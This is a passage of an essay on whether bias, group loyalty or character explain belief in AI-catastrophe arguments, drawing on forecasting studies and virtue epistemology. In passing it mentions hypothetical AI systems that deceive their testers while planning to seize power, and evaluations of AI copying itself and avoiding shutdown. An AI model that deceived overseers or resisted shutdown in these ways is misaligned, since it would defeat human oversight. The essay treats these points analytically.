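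Reputations are also a poor guide because people hear mostly about forecasters who turned out to be right. If 1,000 people guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, about 55 of them will get at least eight right. The early warnings about AI are famous partly because AI turned out to matter, and few people remember who was equally sure about nanobots.

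## Do bias and group loyalty explain why people believe or dismiss the arguments?

The evidence up to 2026 hasn't settled who is right about AI catastrophe, and each side has a theory about why the other is wrong. Critics say believers have fallen for a thrilling story that their friends also believe, while believers say critics are protecting their income or reputation. Philosophers call these debunking explanations, because they trace a belief to causes unrelated to whether it is true.

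### Charismatic threats

The sociologist Max Weber used "charisma" for the quality that leads people to treat someone as having superhuman or exceptional powers. *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) applies the word to dangers. Its main example is Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. The paper compares Skynet to the Siberian tiger, which attracts far more public concern than the endangered sandy blind mole-rat.

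Agar and Vilaça call new evidence about a threat an intrinsic cause of worry, and anything else that makes people worry an extrinsic cause. The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus nearly wipes out humanity, was an extrinsic cause of worry about fungi, since no species in the fungus's group infects mammals. A paper documenting infections in mice would be an intrinsic cause. They accept that ChatGPT's abilities were an intrinsic reason to worry a bit more about superintelligence, but they think Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, has led people to worry more than the evidence warrants.

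They don't estimate the risk itself, though, so they can show that films affect how much people worry but not that people worry too much. They also accept that an extrinsic cause can move people closer to the right level of concern. For example, the film *The Day After Tomorrow* drew attention to climate change, even though it showed an abrupt ice age that climate scientists don't take seriously.

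Films can also make people dismiss a danger, as when Carlsmith first heard about AI risk and asked whether it was like *I, Robot*. But resembling a film is no more a reason to reject an argument than to accept it. *Big bang, low bar* describes a *Washington Post* article in which critics say that claims about AI catastrophe "sound closer to a religion than research". Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, traces such claims to science fiction, religious longing and the interests of the AI industry. Grba also argues that software built to pursue a fixed goal wouldn't make domination its ultimate purpose. But Carlsmith's argument doesn't require it to, because it treats power as a means to other goals.

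### The finite pool of worry

Agar and Vilaça borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If so, worrying more about Skynet leaves less for climate change. Other critics make a similar claim about AI's own risks, that talk of extinction distracts people from biased software, misinformation and lost jobs.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this second claim in three online experiments in 2024, with preregistered hypotheses. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real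 headlines in a single style so that only the content would differ.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi had adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The larger third experiment found no such drop. (They registered 69 hypotheses, so even if none of the effects were real, three or four would be expected to pass the usual test by chance without an adjustment.)

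These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't distract people straight away. They don't show how years of such headlines affect people, or how legislators and newspapers divide their time. The published comparison is also between different AI risks, whereas Agar and Vilaça were mostly concerned about climate change.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues instead that concern about one danger from AI tends to go with concern about others. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, also doubt that attention is a fixed quantity. They point out that California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about such risks, but anyone can check which bills the governor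 signed and vetoed.

Stories about extinction, even famous ones like Skynet's, don't seem to have persuaded most people, though they ought to rouse the public if they are as gripping as Agar and Vilaça suggest. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of these researchers work for groups that want the public to engage with AI policy, so they have a reason to find out which messages work. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also thought AI was less likely to cause a catastrophe than more ordinary harms.

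### Who hears the deeper arguments

Charisma is an even weaker explanation for the beliefs of people who have spent years studying AI risk. The economist Philip Trammell suggests another explanation, which doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. People hear the first arguments for an unusual claim, and those who aren't impressed leave. The others raise objections and hear replies, after which more of them leave. Eventually, nearly everyone who knows the deeper arguments was already inclined to accept them.

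Suppose 1,000 people hear the case for AI catastrophe in rounds, and only those who find a round convincing stay for the next. 100 of them are unusually receptive, and each has a 90% chance of finding any given round convincing. Each of the other 900 has a 20% chance.

| Round | People who hear it | Receptive people convinced | Others convinced | Share of listeners convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
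| First | 1,000 | 90 | 180 | 27% |
| Second | 270 | 81 | 36 | 43% |
| Third | 117 | 73 | 7 | 68% |

Believers could now truthfully say that two thirds of the people who have heard the deepest arguments accept them. But if all 1,000 people had stayed to the end, only about 8% would have found every round convincing. The arguments didn't improve from one round to the next, and the numbers would be the same whether the conclusion was true or false.

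Filtering also affects how sceptics look to believers. If an argument has ten steps, 90% of people accept each step, and their doubts are independent, only 35% will accept all ten. The other 65% will each reject at least one step that nine in ten people accept, but they won't all reject the same one. Believers can then answer each sceptic separately and conclude that sceptics just have odd blind spots, even though sceptics are the majority.

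Filters can also protect a bad argument. If a movement's first claims or its leaders' manners drive critics away, few critics will examine the rest of the case. Some people compare this to email frauds that begin with a story so implausible that only gullible people reply.

Agreement among people who chose to specialise in AI risk is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. The filter doesn't explain as well why people who made their careers building AI became worried later. Swoboda and colleagues mention Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who left Google in 2023 mainly to criticise it freely. The filter also shouldn't reassure someone who left after the first round of argument, because she hasn't heard the replies to her objection, and they may be good.

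### Which arguments people discover

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) worries, among other things, about an earlier kind of selection, which affects what arguments people discover and pass on. Some people work full-time on finding reasons to worry about AI, and he thinks no community has put as much effort into finding reasons not to. He considers the risk important but thinks something has gone wrong when people treat catastrophe as almost certain.

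Suppose there are 50 good points on each side. If full-time researchers find 40 reasons to worry, and critics working in their spare time find 10 reasons not to, someone who reads them all could weigh each one fairly and still end up too worried, because she can't weigh the points nobody has found.

Some believers reply that the debate is old enough for both sides to have found most of the arguments. The counts might now be 49 and 40, and the imbalance would hardly matter. This reply would be more convincing if the subject hadn't changed, but people have had much less time to look for arguments about systems that learn from data.

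Sempere also notes that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI companies and safety groups are based, often become more worried about AI catastrophe. He suspects social pressure, but they may also be learning something. If so, they should be able to say which argument or experiment changed their minds, and people elsewhere can then examine it. Believers add that people in most other places are under pressure to find the idea ridiculous, and some say they needed like-minded friends before they could think about it calmly.

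### A review of 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for hidden assumptions in the academic literature on existential risk from AI. They searched two databases of scholarly journals in September 2024 and kept 81 papers after removing duplicates and irrelevant results. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support. Some papers treated machine consciousness as inevitable without explaining how it would arise. Others gave precise probabilities for events that nobody knows how to predict, which Bareis and colleagues think makes guesswork look objective. Almost none discussed the chips, investment and politics that the future of AI depends on, and many ignored counterarguments. Bareis and colleagues also object to dramatic language, and to technology companies that promote stories about all-powerful AI to increase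 their value.

This is useful evidence that much of the published case is poor, but its conclusion may still be true. Bareis and colleagues left out books and blogs, where much of the debate has taken place, and Carlsmith's argument doesn't require machines to be conscious. Bareis and colleagues also aren't neutral, since they want attention to shift from the worst possible outcomes to how society uses AI now. They name Marc Andreessen among the people whose political ties helped bring the existential risk agenda into American policymaking, but he attacked that agenda in his 2023 essay. Someone who believes that powerful technologists are behind the alarm could easily overlook the ones who oppose it.

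### Reasons to dismiss the danger

People engage in motivated reasoning when their wishes steer them towards a conclusion. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, including the philosopher Joshua May, think it is common among AI's critics in universities and the arts, who accept weak arguments against AI because it threatens their income and status. The psychologist Paul Bloom has said that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. Weak arguments against AI are also easy to find, because writers gain attention by supplying them, and in some circles people see opposing AI as a sign of moral seriousness.

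Kumar and colleagues support this with the example of environmental objections to AI. They calculate that a year of heavy chatbot use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for about 14 tonnes. They also say that for decades few people objected to data centres on environmental grounds, and that the objections grew once AI had become unpopular for other reasons. If the same people ignored similar harms from technology they liked, that would be better evidence of bias than merely having something to lose.

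However, Kumar and colleagues write about people who call today's AI useless, dirty or stolen, not people who dismiss the risk of extinction. They list extinction among the worries that deserve more attention. Their account might also explain why some people dismiss that risk, since someone who needs to believe that chatbots are worthless will find it hard to believe that later AI could be dangerous. But many critics of today's AI fear what it will become, and many people who dismiss the risk of catastrophe are enthusiastic about AI.

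AI enthusiasts can have financial motives. Swoboda and colleagues write that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have typically played risks down. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, was sceptical of speculative predictions about AI and wanted people to focus on its current problems. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies and could lose money if governments restrict them.

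But critics also accuse companies of playing up the risks. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees talk of existential risk as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI. A company might gain by hinting that its product is powerful enough to end the world, and it might also gain by promising that the product is safe. But if people explain both warnings and reassurances by greed, what a company says can't be evidence that greed motivates it. Whether the company supports rules that would reduce its profits would be better evidence.

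Researchers have reputations to protect as well. Thorstad's colleagues regarded AI catastrophe as too silly to study, an attitude that discourages young philosophers from examining whether it deserves study. Believers are tempted in the opposite direction. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's work pointed out that if people in AI safety are right, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas a professional forecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. None of this is direct evidence of what anyone thinks, and a clever critic can invent a motive for almost any belief.

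### An eight-week argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find out whether people disagree because they haven't listened to the other side. In April and May 2023, after its larger forecasting tournament, the institute paid 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to spend eight weeks reading, writing and talking to one another. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

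During the project, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates said the project's arguments weren't the reason.

Laziness and misunderstanding are poor explanations for this result. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Trammell's filter can't have kept the deeper arguments from these sceptics, because they were paid to stay. Their reaction suggests that many careful people who heard the whole case would remain unpersuaded. But the institute chose them because they already disagreed strongly with the other group, so they aren't a random sample.

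The two groups agreed more than their headline forecasts suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. The groups disagreed mainly about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

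The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

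The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. Most of the other questions mattered much more to one group than to the other. The concerned participants cared most about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power.

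People who start with different probabilities can keep disagreeing even when they respond to evidence in the same way. Suppose two people agree that a new finding is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. If one starts at a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the other at 25%, the first should move to about 0.3% and the second to 50%. The gap between them about doubles, even though neither is being stubborn.

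This doesn't rule out bias in either group, because bias may have influenced their starting views. Both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, which could reflect group loyalty or a sensible respect for people who know the subject. The preference for long arguments is ambiguous too. Anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, and that takes more steps than pointing out that it never has. But long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when a shorter one wasn't possible.

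### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied a much larger group by collecting what guests on the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast had said about the risks and effects of AI. Three language models broke each guest's reasoning into factual claims, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements, and filled in unstated premises. Two people checked the results for 30 speakers.

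The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found 7,526 pairs with contradictory conclusions. For each pair, they identified the root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were resolved. The table shows how common the four main kinds of premise were in the arguments, and how often each was the root of a disagreement.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
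|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Optimists and pessimists mostly disagree about what will happen and why. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and expects good AI systems to protect people from bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that systems will modify themselves and that people won't get a second chance after a fatal mistake.

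This fits the idea that careful people start from different premises. But Koçak and colleagues studied only what the guests said, and make no claim about why they believed it. A guest whose salary depended on AI would be unlikely to give that as a premise. He would say that AI will improve gradually, and the models would include only that forecast. So the study shows what the two sides need to investigate, but not whether wishful thinking or group loyalty led them to their forecasts. Koçak and colleagues also warn that disagreements of this kind could harden into conflicts of identity, which would be harder to resolve with evidence.

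### Bad motives and good arguments

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Kumar and colleagues are careful to avoid it. After describing the motives of AI's critics, they say that these motives don't refute anything, and go on to examine the arguments. Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, which has funded a great deal of work on AI risk, but the source of his funding has no bearing on whether power is useful for many goals, as he claims.

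Motives matter more when we have to take someone's word. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and an expert who has examined it says that it is. If she would call a dangerous system dangerous 90% of the time and a safe one dangerous 30% of the time, your credence should rise to 25%. If her job inclined her to raise alarms, so that she would call a safe system dangerous 80% of the time, your credence should rise only to about 11%. Her bias gives you no reason to go below 10%, though people often do so when they decide that an alarmist must be wrong.

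A statement that goes against the speaker's interests can be stronger evidence than usual. The same expert might say the system is safe, although her employer depends on donations from worried people. If she would say this 40% of the time about a safe system and only 5% of the time about a dangerous one, your credence that it is dangerous should fall from 10% to 1.4%. Warnings from AI executives are harder to interpret, because it isn't clear whether the warnings are bad for business.

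Most real cases mix argument with testimony. Readers can check for themselves whether Carlsmith's conclusion follows from his six premises, but they can't check in the same way whether the third premise deserves a probability of 40% rather than 10%. Many will partly trust his judgement on that. Evidence that his colleagues or his funder had influenced him would be a reason to rely less on the 40%, but not to reject the premise.

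Listeners who discount biased testimony can also make the problem worse. If everyone halves the estimates of people who work on AI safety, a researcher who wants the public to believe the chance of catastrophe is 10% has a reason to say 20%. There is little evidence that researchers do this, but listeners who suspect it may discount the estimates even more, and honest researchers will then have trouble being believed.

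An author's bias can mislead even a reader who checks every step, because it affects what the author leaves out. Someone who wants AI to be dangerous, or wants it to be safe, can write an essay that contains only true sentences but omits the best objection. To find what is missing, readers can look for critics the author didn't choose.

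## Does judging the thinker's character help in weighing the argument?

How likely Carlsmith's premises are depends on the evidence, not on who accepts them. Someone deciding how worried to be about AI could therefore study the evidence and ignore everyone's virtues and vices, including her own. If she weighs the evidence correctly, it is hard to see what she would gain by asking whether she had also been humble or brave.

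### Advice without a number

The virtues also seem too vague to guide anyone. A researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and then learn that most of her colleagues put it near 0.1%. If she is humble, she will presumably move towards their estimate, and if she is courageous, she will stay at 10%. She can't work out from "be humble but courageous" whether to say 10%, 3% or 0.5%, because she could defend any of these as the right mixture.

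Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two vices doesn't help, because each side can describe its own habit as the mean. A believer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% can place himself between people who are certain of doom and people who refuse to read the argument. A sceptic who puts it at 0.1% can place himself between people who panic and people who won't discuss the subject. Both descriptions are accurate, so neither shows who is closer to the truth.

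These are good objections to using virtues to calculate a credence. But the evidence a person has depends on what she went looking for. Someone who has read ten essays by believers and none by critics has reasoned badly even if her credence fits what she read, because she could easily have read the critics. To explain what she did wrong, we have to describe how she inquires. Character also matters when people rely on someone else's judgement, as most readers do with Carlsmith's 40% for his third premise.

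Alsharif and Symons (2020), in *Open-mindedness as a Corrective Virtue*, suggest a way to stop each side from claiming the mean. They follow the philosopher Philippa Foot, who thought courage was a virtue only because people tend to run away when they should stand firm. They argue that open-mindedness similarly corrects confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. This bias affects which evidence people notice, how charitably they interpret it and whose company they prefer. So a person should ask which way her own habits push her and resist them, rather than look for a midpoint between the two sides. The believer at 30% checks whether she is as charitable to reassuring experiments as to alarming ones, and the sceptic checks the reverse.

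Alsharif and Symons add that the bias can make people accept invalid reasoning. Hardly anyone would argue that dentists are human, Jack is human, and so Jack is a dentist. But a believer might argue that an AI planning to seize power would deceive its testers, that this AI deceived its testers, and so it is planning to seize power. A sceptic might argue that an imaginary danger would make good films, that AI catastrophe makes good films, and so it is imaginary. Both arguments have the same flaw as the one about Jack.

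Resisting a bias still doesn't tell anyone how far to move, and people can overcorrect.

### Practical wisdom

Aristotelians reply that nobody should expect a formula. A virtuous person needs practical wisdom, the ability to judge what to do in a particular case. For example, an experienced doctor may be right to depart from the usual treatment for an unusual patient, even if she can't state a general rule for when to do so.

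The philosopher Howard Curzer complains that ethicists sometimes use practical wisdom as a "magical incantation". Asked how virtuous people manage a difficult choice, they answer "practical wisdom" without explaining how it works. The complaint is especially fair when the subject is AI catastrophe. A doctor acquires judgement by treating many patients and seeing what happens to them, but nobody has comparable experience of superhuman AI.

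Practical wisdom is more useful for deciding where each virtue belongs. The researcher with sceptical colleagues may need courage to keep studying AI catastrophe and humility in choosing her credence. She can continue her research while lowering her estimate to 3%. Much of the conflict between the two virtues disappears once she separates how much attention the argument deserves from how far to believe it, though she still has to judge whether 3% is right.

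### Open-mindedness in three stages

Khorasanee (2024), in *Being Open-Minded about Open-Mindedness*, proposes a definition of open-mindedness that doesn't assume it is good. An open-minded person doesn't screen out claims because of their conclusion or source, assesses them impartially, and then updates her beliefs to match her assessment. Being partial towards a claim at any stage is credulity, and being partial against it is closed-mindedness. Khorasanee uses both words without implying criticism, and thinks either attitude can be appropriate, depending on the person's goals, time and expertise, and on how badly a false claim could mislead her.

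Assessing a claim impartially means giving it the same scrutiny as any similar claim. A politician who reads every economic report carelessly is incompetent, but she is closed-minded only if she judges reports more harshly when she dislikes their conclusions.

Someone can understand a claim well and still be closed-minded about it. Khorasanee describes a man who rejects relativity but has to explain it to another person, so he masters the theory while making sure that it never affects his own beliefs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, the worried and the sceptical participants could summarise each other's arguments well. By Khorasanee's standard, this doesn't show that they were open-minded, because they might have learned the arguments without letting them affect their beliefs. They also barely changed their estimates, but that doesn't show that they were closed-minded,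 since they might have assessed the arguments fairly and found them weak.

Under this definition, Alexander is closed-minded about new theories of the Bronze Age, and may be right to be. Khorasanee thinks people are slow to recognise their own closed-mindedness when they regard it as a vice. A sceptic who says "I've closed my mind on this because I have no time to study it" has at least given a reason others can examine.

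Khorasanee tentatively suggests that openness, or even credulity, suits benign circumstances, in which sources are honest and people have the time and energy to think, while closed-mindedness suits hostile ones. This is hard to apply because believers and dismissers disagree about which circumstances they are in. Someone who thinks AI companies invent dangers for publicity will feel entitled to ignore their warnings, but she may have formed that opinion by reading only one side.

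### A layperson, an AI researcher and a funder

A nurse who has a few free hours and can't check claims about how AI systems learn can ignore most of what people write about AI catastrophe. A clever essay could easily mislead her, and few of her decisions depend on whether the risk is 1% or 5%. But she should be careful how she chooses what to ignore. Khorasanee contrasts two people who book a walking holiday for their friends. One leaves it late and books the first route he finds, which is negligent. The other has a favourite route and avoids reading bad reviews of it, which is closed-minded. The nurse would do better to read one good essay from each side than three from the side she already prefers, and to change her mind only a little.

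An AI researcher has less excuse for screening arguments by their source. She has the training to examine much of the argument, and other people may rely on her opinion. She would find it hard to justify refusing to read a paper because a philosopher wrote it. If she wants an experiment replicated before she accepts that a model deceives its testers, she should also want replication before she accepts that new training has fixed the problem.

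A funder's circumstances are less favourable, because many of the people who explain the danger to her also want her money. Yet she can't put off her decision for long, since ignoring the subject means spending the money on something else. Unlike the nurse, she can improve her circumstances by paying a sceptic to attack a proposal or asking rival applicants to review each other's work. She also has to assess whether a particular project would reduce the risk, which the nurse can ignore. A claim that it would deserves the same scrutiny as a charity's claim that its medicines save lives.

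Khorasanee's account doesn't give any of these people a number, but it helps each of them decide what to read and whom to ask.

### A careful person who turns out to be wrong

Suppose a man studies the argument for years, pays critics to find his mistakes, and becomes 90% confident that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2045. No catastrophe has happened by then, and making AI safe turns out to have been easier than he thought.

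A responsibilist such as Baehr could still admire him, because he cared about the truth and acted as someone who cares about it should. Zagzebski might hesitate, since in her view a virtue requires reliable success as well as a good motive. A reliabilist judges a method by its record, and she would need more than one miss to be confident about his. Suppose she initially thinks his method is equally likely to be right 80% of the time or only 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. After one miss, she should lower the probability that it is right 80% of the time from 50% to about 29%.

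A thinker's conduct matters most when we are deciding whether to blame him. If we are deciding whether to trust his next forecast, good motives can't make up for a bad method. Khorasanee describes an open-minded student who does his best in a class that is too hard for him, makes logical errors, and leaves more confused than he arrived, although everything the teacher told him was true. His good intentions don't make his conclusions reliable. Alsharif and Symons describe the reverse case, a dogmatic scientist who ignores contrary experiments and happens to be right, though her bias would usually lead her astray.

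### Do open-minded people forecast better?

Researchers can test whether the traits that responsibilists admire correlate with accuracy, at least on questions that are answered within months. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts in a two-year tournament. The 199 questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. Participants also took tests of intelligence and political knowledge, and answered a seven-item questionnaire about actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to weigh evidence without favouring one's own beliefs.

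Mellers and colleagues measured error with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. The participants averaged 0.30, while someone who gave every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.53.

The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with error. A negative correlation means people with higher scores tended to make smaller errors. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that the higher-scoring of two forecasters is also the more accurate, assuming the scores follow bell curves.

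| Measure | Correlation with error | Chance that the higher scorer is more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Open-minded thinking (questionnaire) | −0.10 | 53% |
| Political knowledge (second-year test) | −0.20 | 56% |
| Reasoning about patterns | −0.23 | 57% |
| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 | 60% |
| Number of forecasts per question | −0.49 | 66% |

Open-minded thinking accounted for only about 1% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation might have been larger in a more varied group, since these volunteers rated themselves as very open-minded, averaging 5.9 out of 7, with nobody below 4. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) reviewed 89 correlations from 16 papers and found similarly weak correlations for this trait elsewhere, −0.15 in one sample and zero in another. A forecaster's past accuracy generally predicted their later accuracy much better than open-mindedness did.

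People's behaviour also predicted accuracy better than their descriptions of themselves. Forecasters who revised their estimates often did well, and Atanasov and Himmelstein report that those who made small revisions did better than those who made large ones. However, Mellers and colleagues found that frequent revisers' first forecasts were no more accurate than other people's. Their advantage came from using news that arrived before the deadline, and with AI catastrophe the most important news might come too late to use.

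In three studies, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (*Role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, 2013) found that open-minded thinking was the only one of four traits that predicted how well people estimated uncertain quantities, because open-minded people collected more information first. Collecting more information helps only if the available information is a good guide to the outcome, and people disagree about whether that is true for AI catastrophe.

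The tournament also differed from forecasting AI catastrophe in that its questions stayed open for an average of 109 days and participants received constant feedback. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, consider such tournaments a poor fit for existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The scoring would also hardly separate the two sides. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.02, and someone who gave it 1% gets 0.0002. That difference is small compared with an average score of 0.30, so a person could overestimate every rare disaster tenfold and still score as an excellent forecaster.

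The Brier score also treats false alarms and missed warnings as equally bad. Mellers and colleagues point out that intelligence analysts raise the alarm more readily when a miss would do serious harm, or when they have recently been blamed for one, as they were after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They became more reluctant after being blamed for wrongly reporting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Someone who says "the risk from AI is high" may likewise be expressing how bad she thinks a catastrophe would be, as well as how likely.

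People who want to find good forecasters can do better by testing them than by asking about their character. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy about many kinds of events. But even a good test can't show who is right about an event that can happen at most once.

Organisations can also improve the conditions in which people reason. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to training in probability, and some to teams that shared information and questioned one another's reasons. Together, training and teamwork predicted accuracy about as well as intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness combined. Neil Levy argues in the volume edited by Alfano and colleagues that changing the environment is, for many purposes, the best way to improve how people think. An AI company can rearrange its teams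 more easily than it can change its employees' temperaments.

### When a group gains from its members' faults

A trait can also make one person less accurate but help the group. *Mandevillian intelligence* (Smart, 2017) names this possibility after Bernard Mandeville, an eighteenth-century writer who argued that private vices could make a society prosper.

Smart discusses a 2008 experiment by Mason and colleagues in which people guessed numbers between 0 and 100. Each number had a hidden score, and players could see the guesses and scores of their neighbours in a network. When the scores rose to a single peak, groups that spread information quickly did best. When there were several peaks, a partly connected network found the highest one fastest, and when the best answer was a narrow spike, the slowest network tended to do best. Groups that shared everything at once could settle on the first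 decent answer. Smart infers that a stubborn person who won't copy a neighbour's better answer can help as a slower network does, by keeping the group from agreeing too soon.

Something similar may have happened in science. Smart cites a study by Solomon, who concluded that geologists' biases and stubbornness helped their field as it came to accept continental drift. Smart doesn't claim that such faults always help, or that groups can't succeed without them.

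Philosophers call it the division of cognitive labour when researchers spread out across rival ideas. Fleisher gives the acid theory of stomach ulcers an 80% chance of being true and the bacterial theory a 15% chance. Suppose ten researchers each have an independent 50% chance of proving a true theory if they work on it. If all ten choose the acid theory, the chance that someone finds the right answer is about 80%. If two of them switch to the bacterial theory, it rises to 91%. But if everyone prefers to work on the theory they think is most likely, only people who overestimate the bacterial theory's chances will switch.

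A community can have good reason to tolerate members whose estimates of the risk look much too high. Some people who warned early about AI risk may have been overconfident and still helped others, and the same may be true of a stubborn sceptic in an AI safety group. In a book chapter, Smart suggests that whether a trait is a vice can depend on whether we are judging the person or the group.

None of this makes an overconfident person's estimate correct. She also cannot defend the estimate by saying that her confidence helps the group. That benefit is a reason to continue her work, which she could do with a credence of 5%. Smart acknowledges that incentives can have the same effect as a cognitive fault. If a funder pays people to study neglected ideas, those ideas get studied without anyone having to overrate them.

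Groups in the network experiments could also recover from bad guesses, because every guess received a score. Smart notes that variety is seldom worth preserving forever. In a simulation Smart and colleagues ran in 2010, groups did better when their members began with few connections and gained more over time. People can similarly work separately and then compare results on claims they can test on present AI systems, but they can't do this with the claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity.

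Bad guesses in the experiment also did little harm. An overconfident researcher who explores an unlikely idea mostly wastes her own time, but an overconfident official can impose a useless law on a whole country, and an overconfident executive can release a dangerous system. The more power people have over others, the less they can excuse their overconfidence by saying that groups need variety.

*Mandevillian vices* describes traits that benefit the person who has them but harm the group. Deference can be such a trait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the median of the tournament's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation. A person who copies the median will usually become more accurate, but if everyone copies it, the group loses the separate judgements that made the median accurate.

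The researcher whose colleagues put the risk near 0.1% can avoid this by giving them two numbers. She can say that her own reasoning leads her to 10% and that she would settle on 3% after hearing theirs. Her colleagues then learn what she thought before they influenced her, and she can still take their disagreement seriously.
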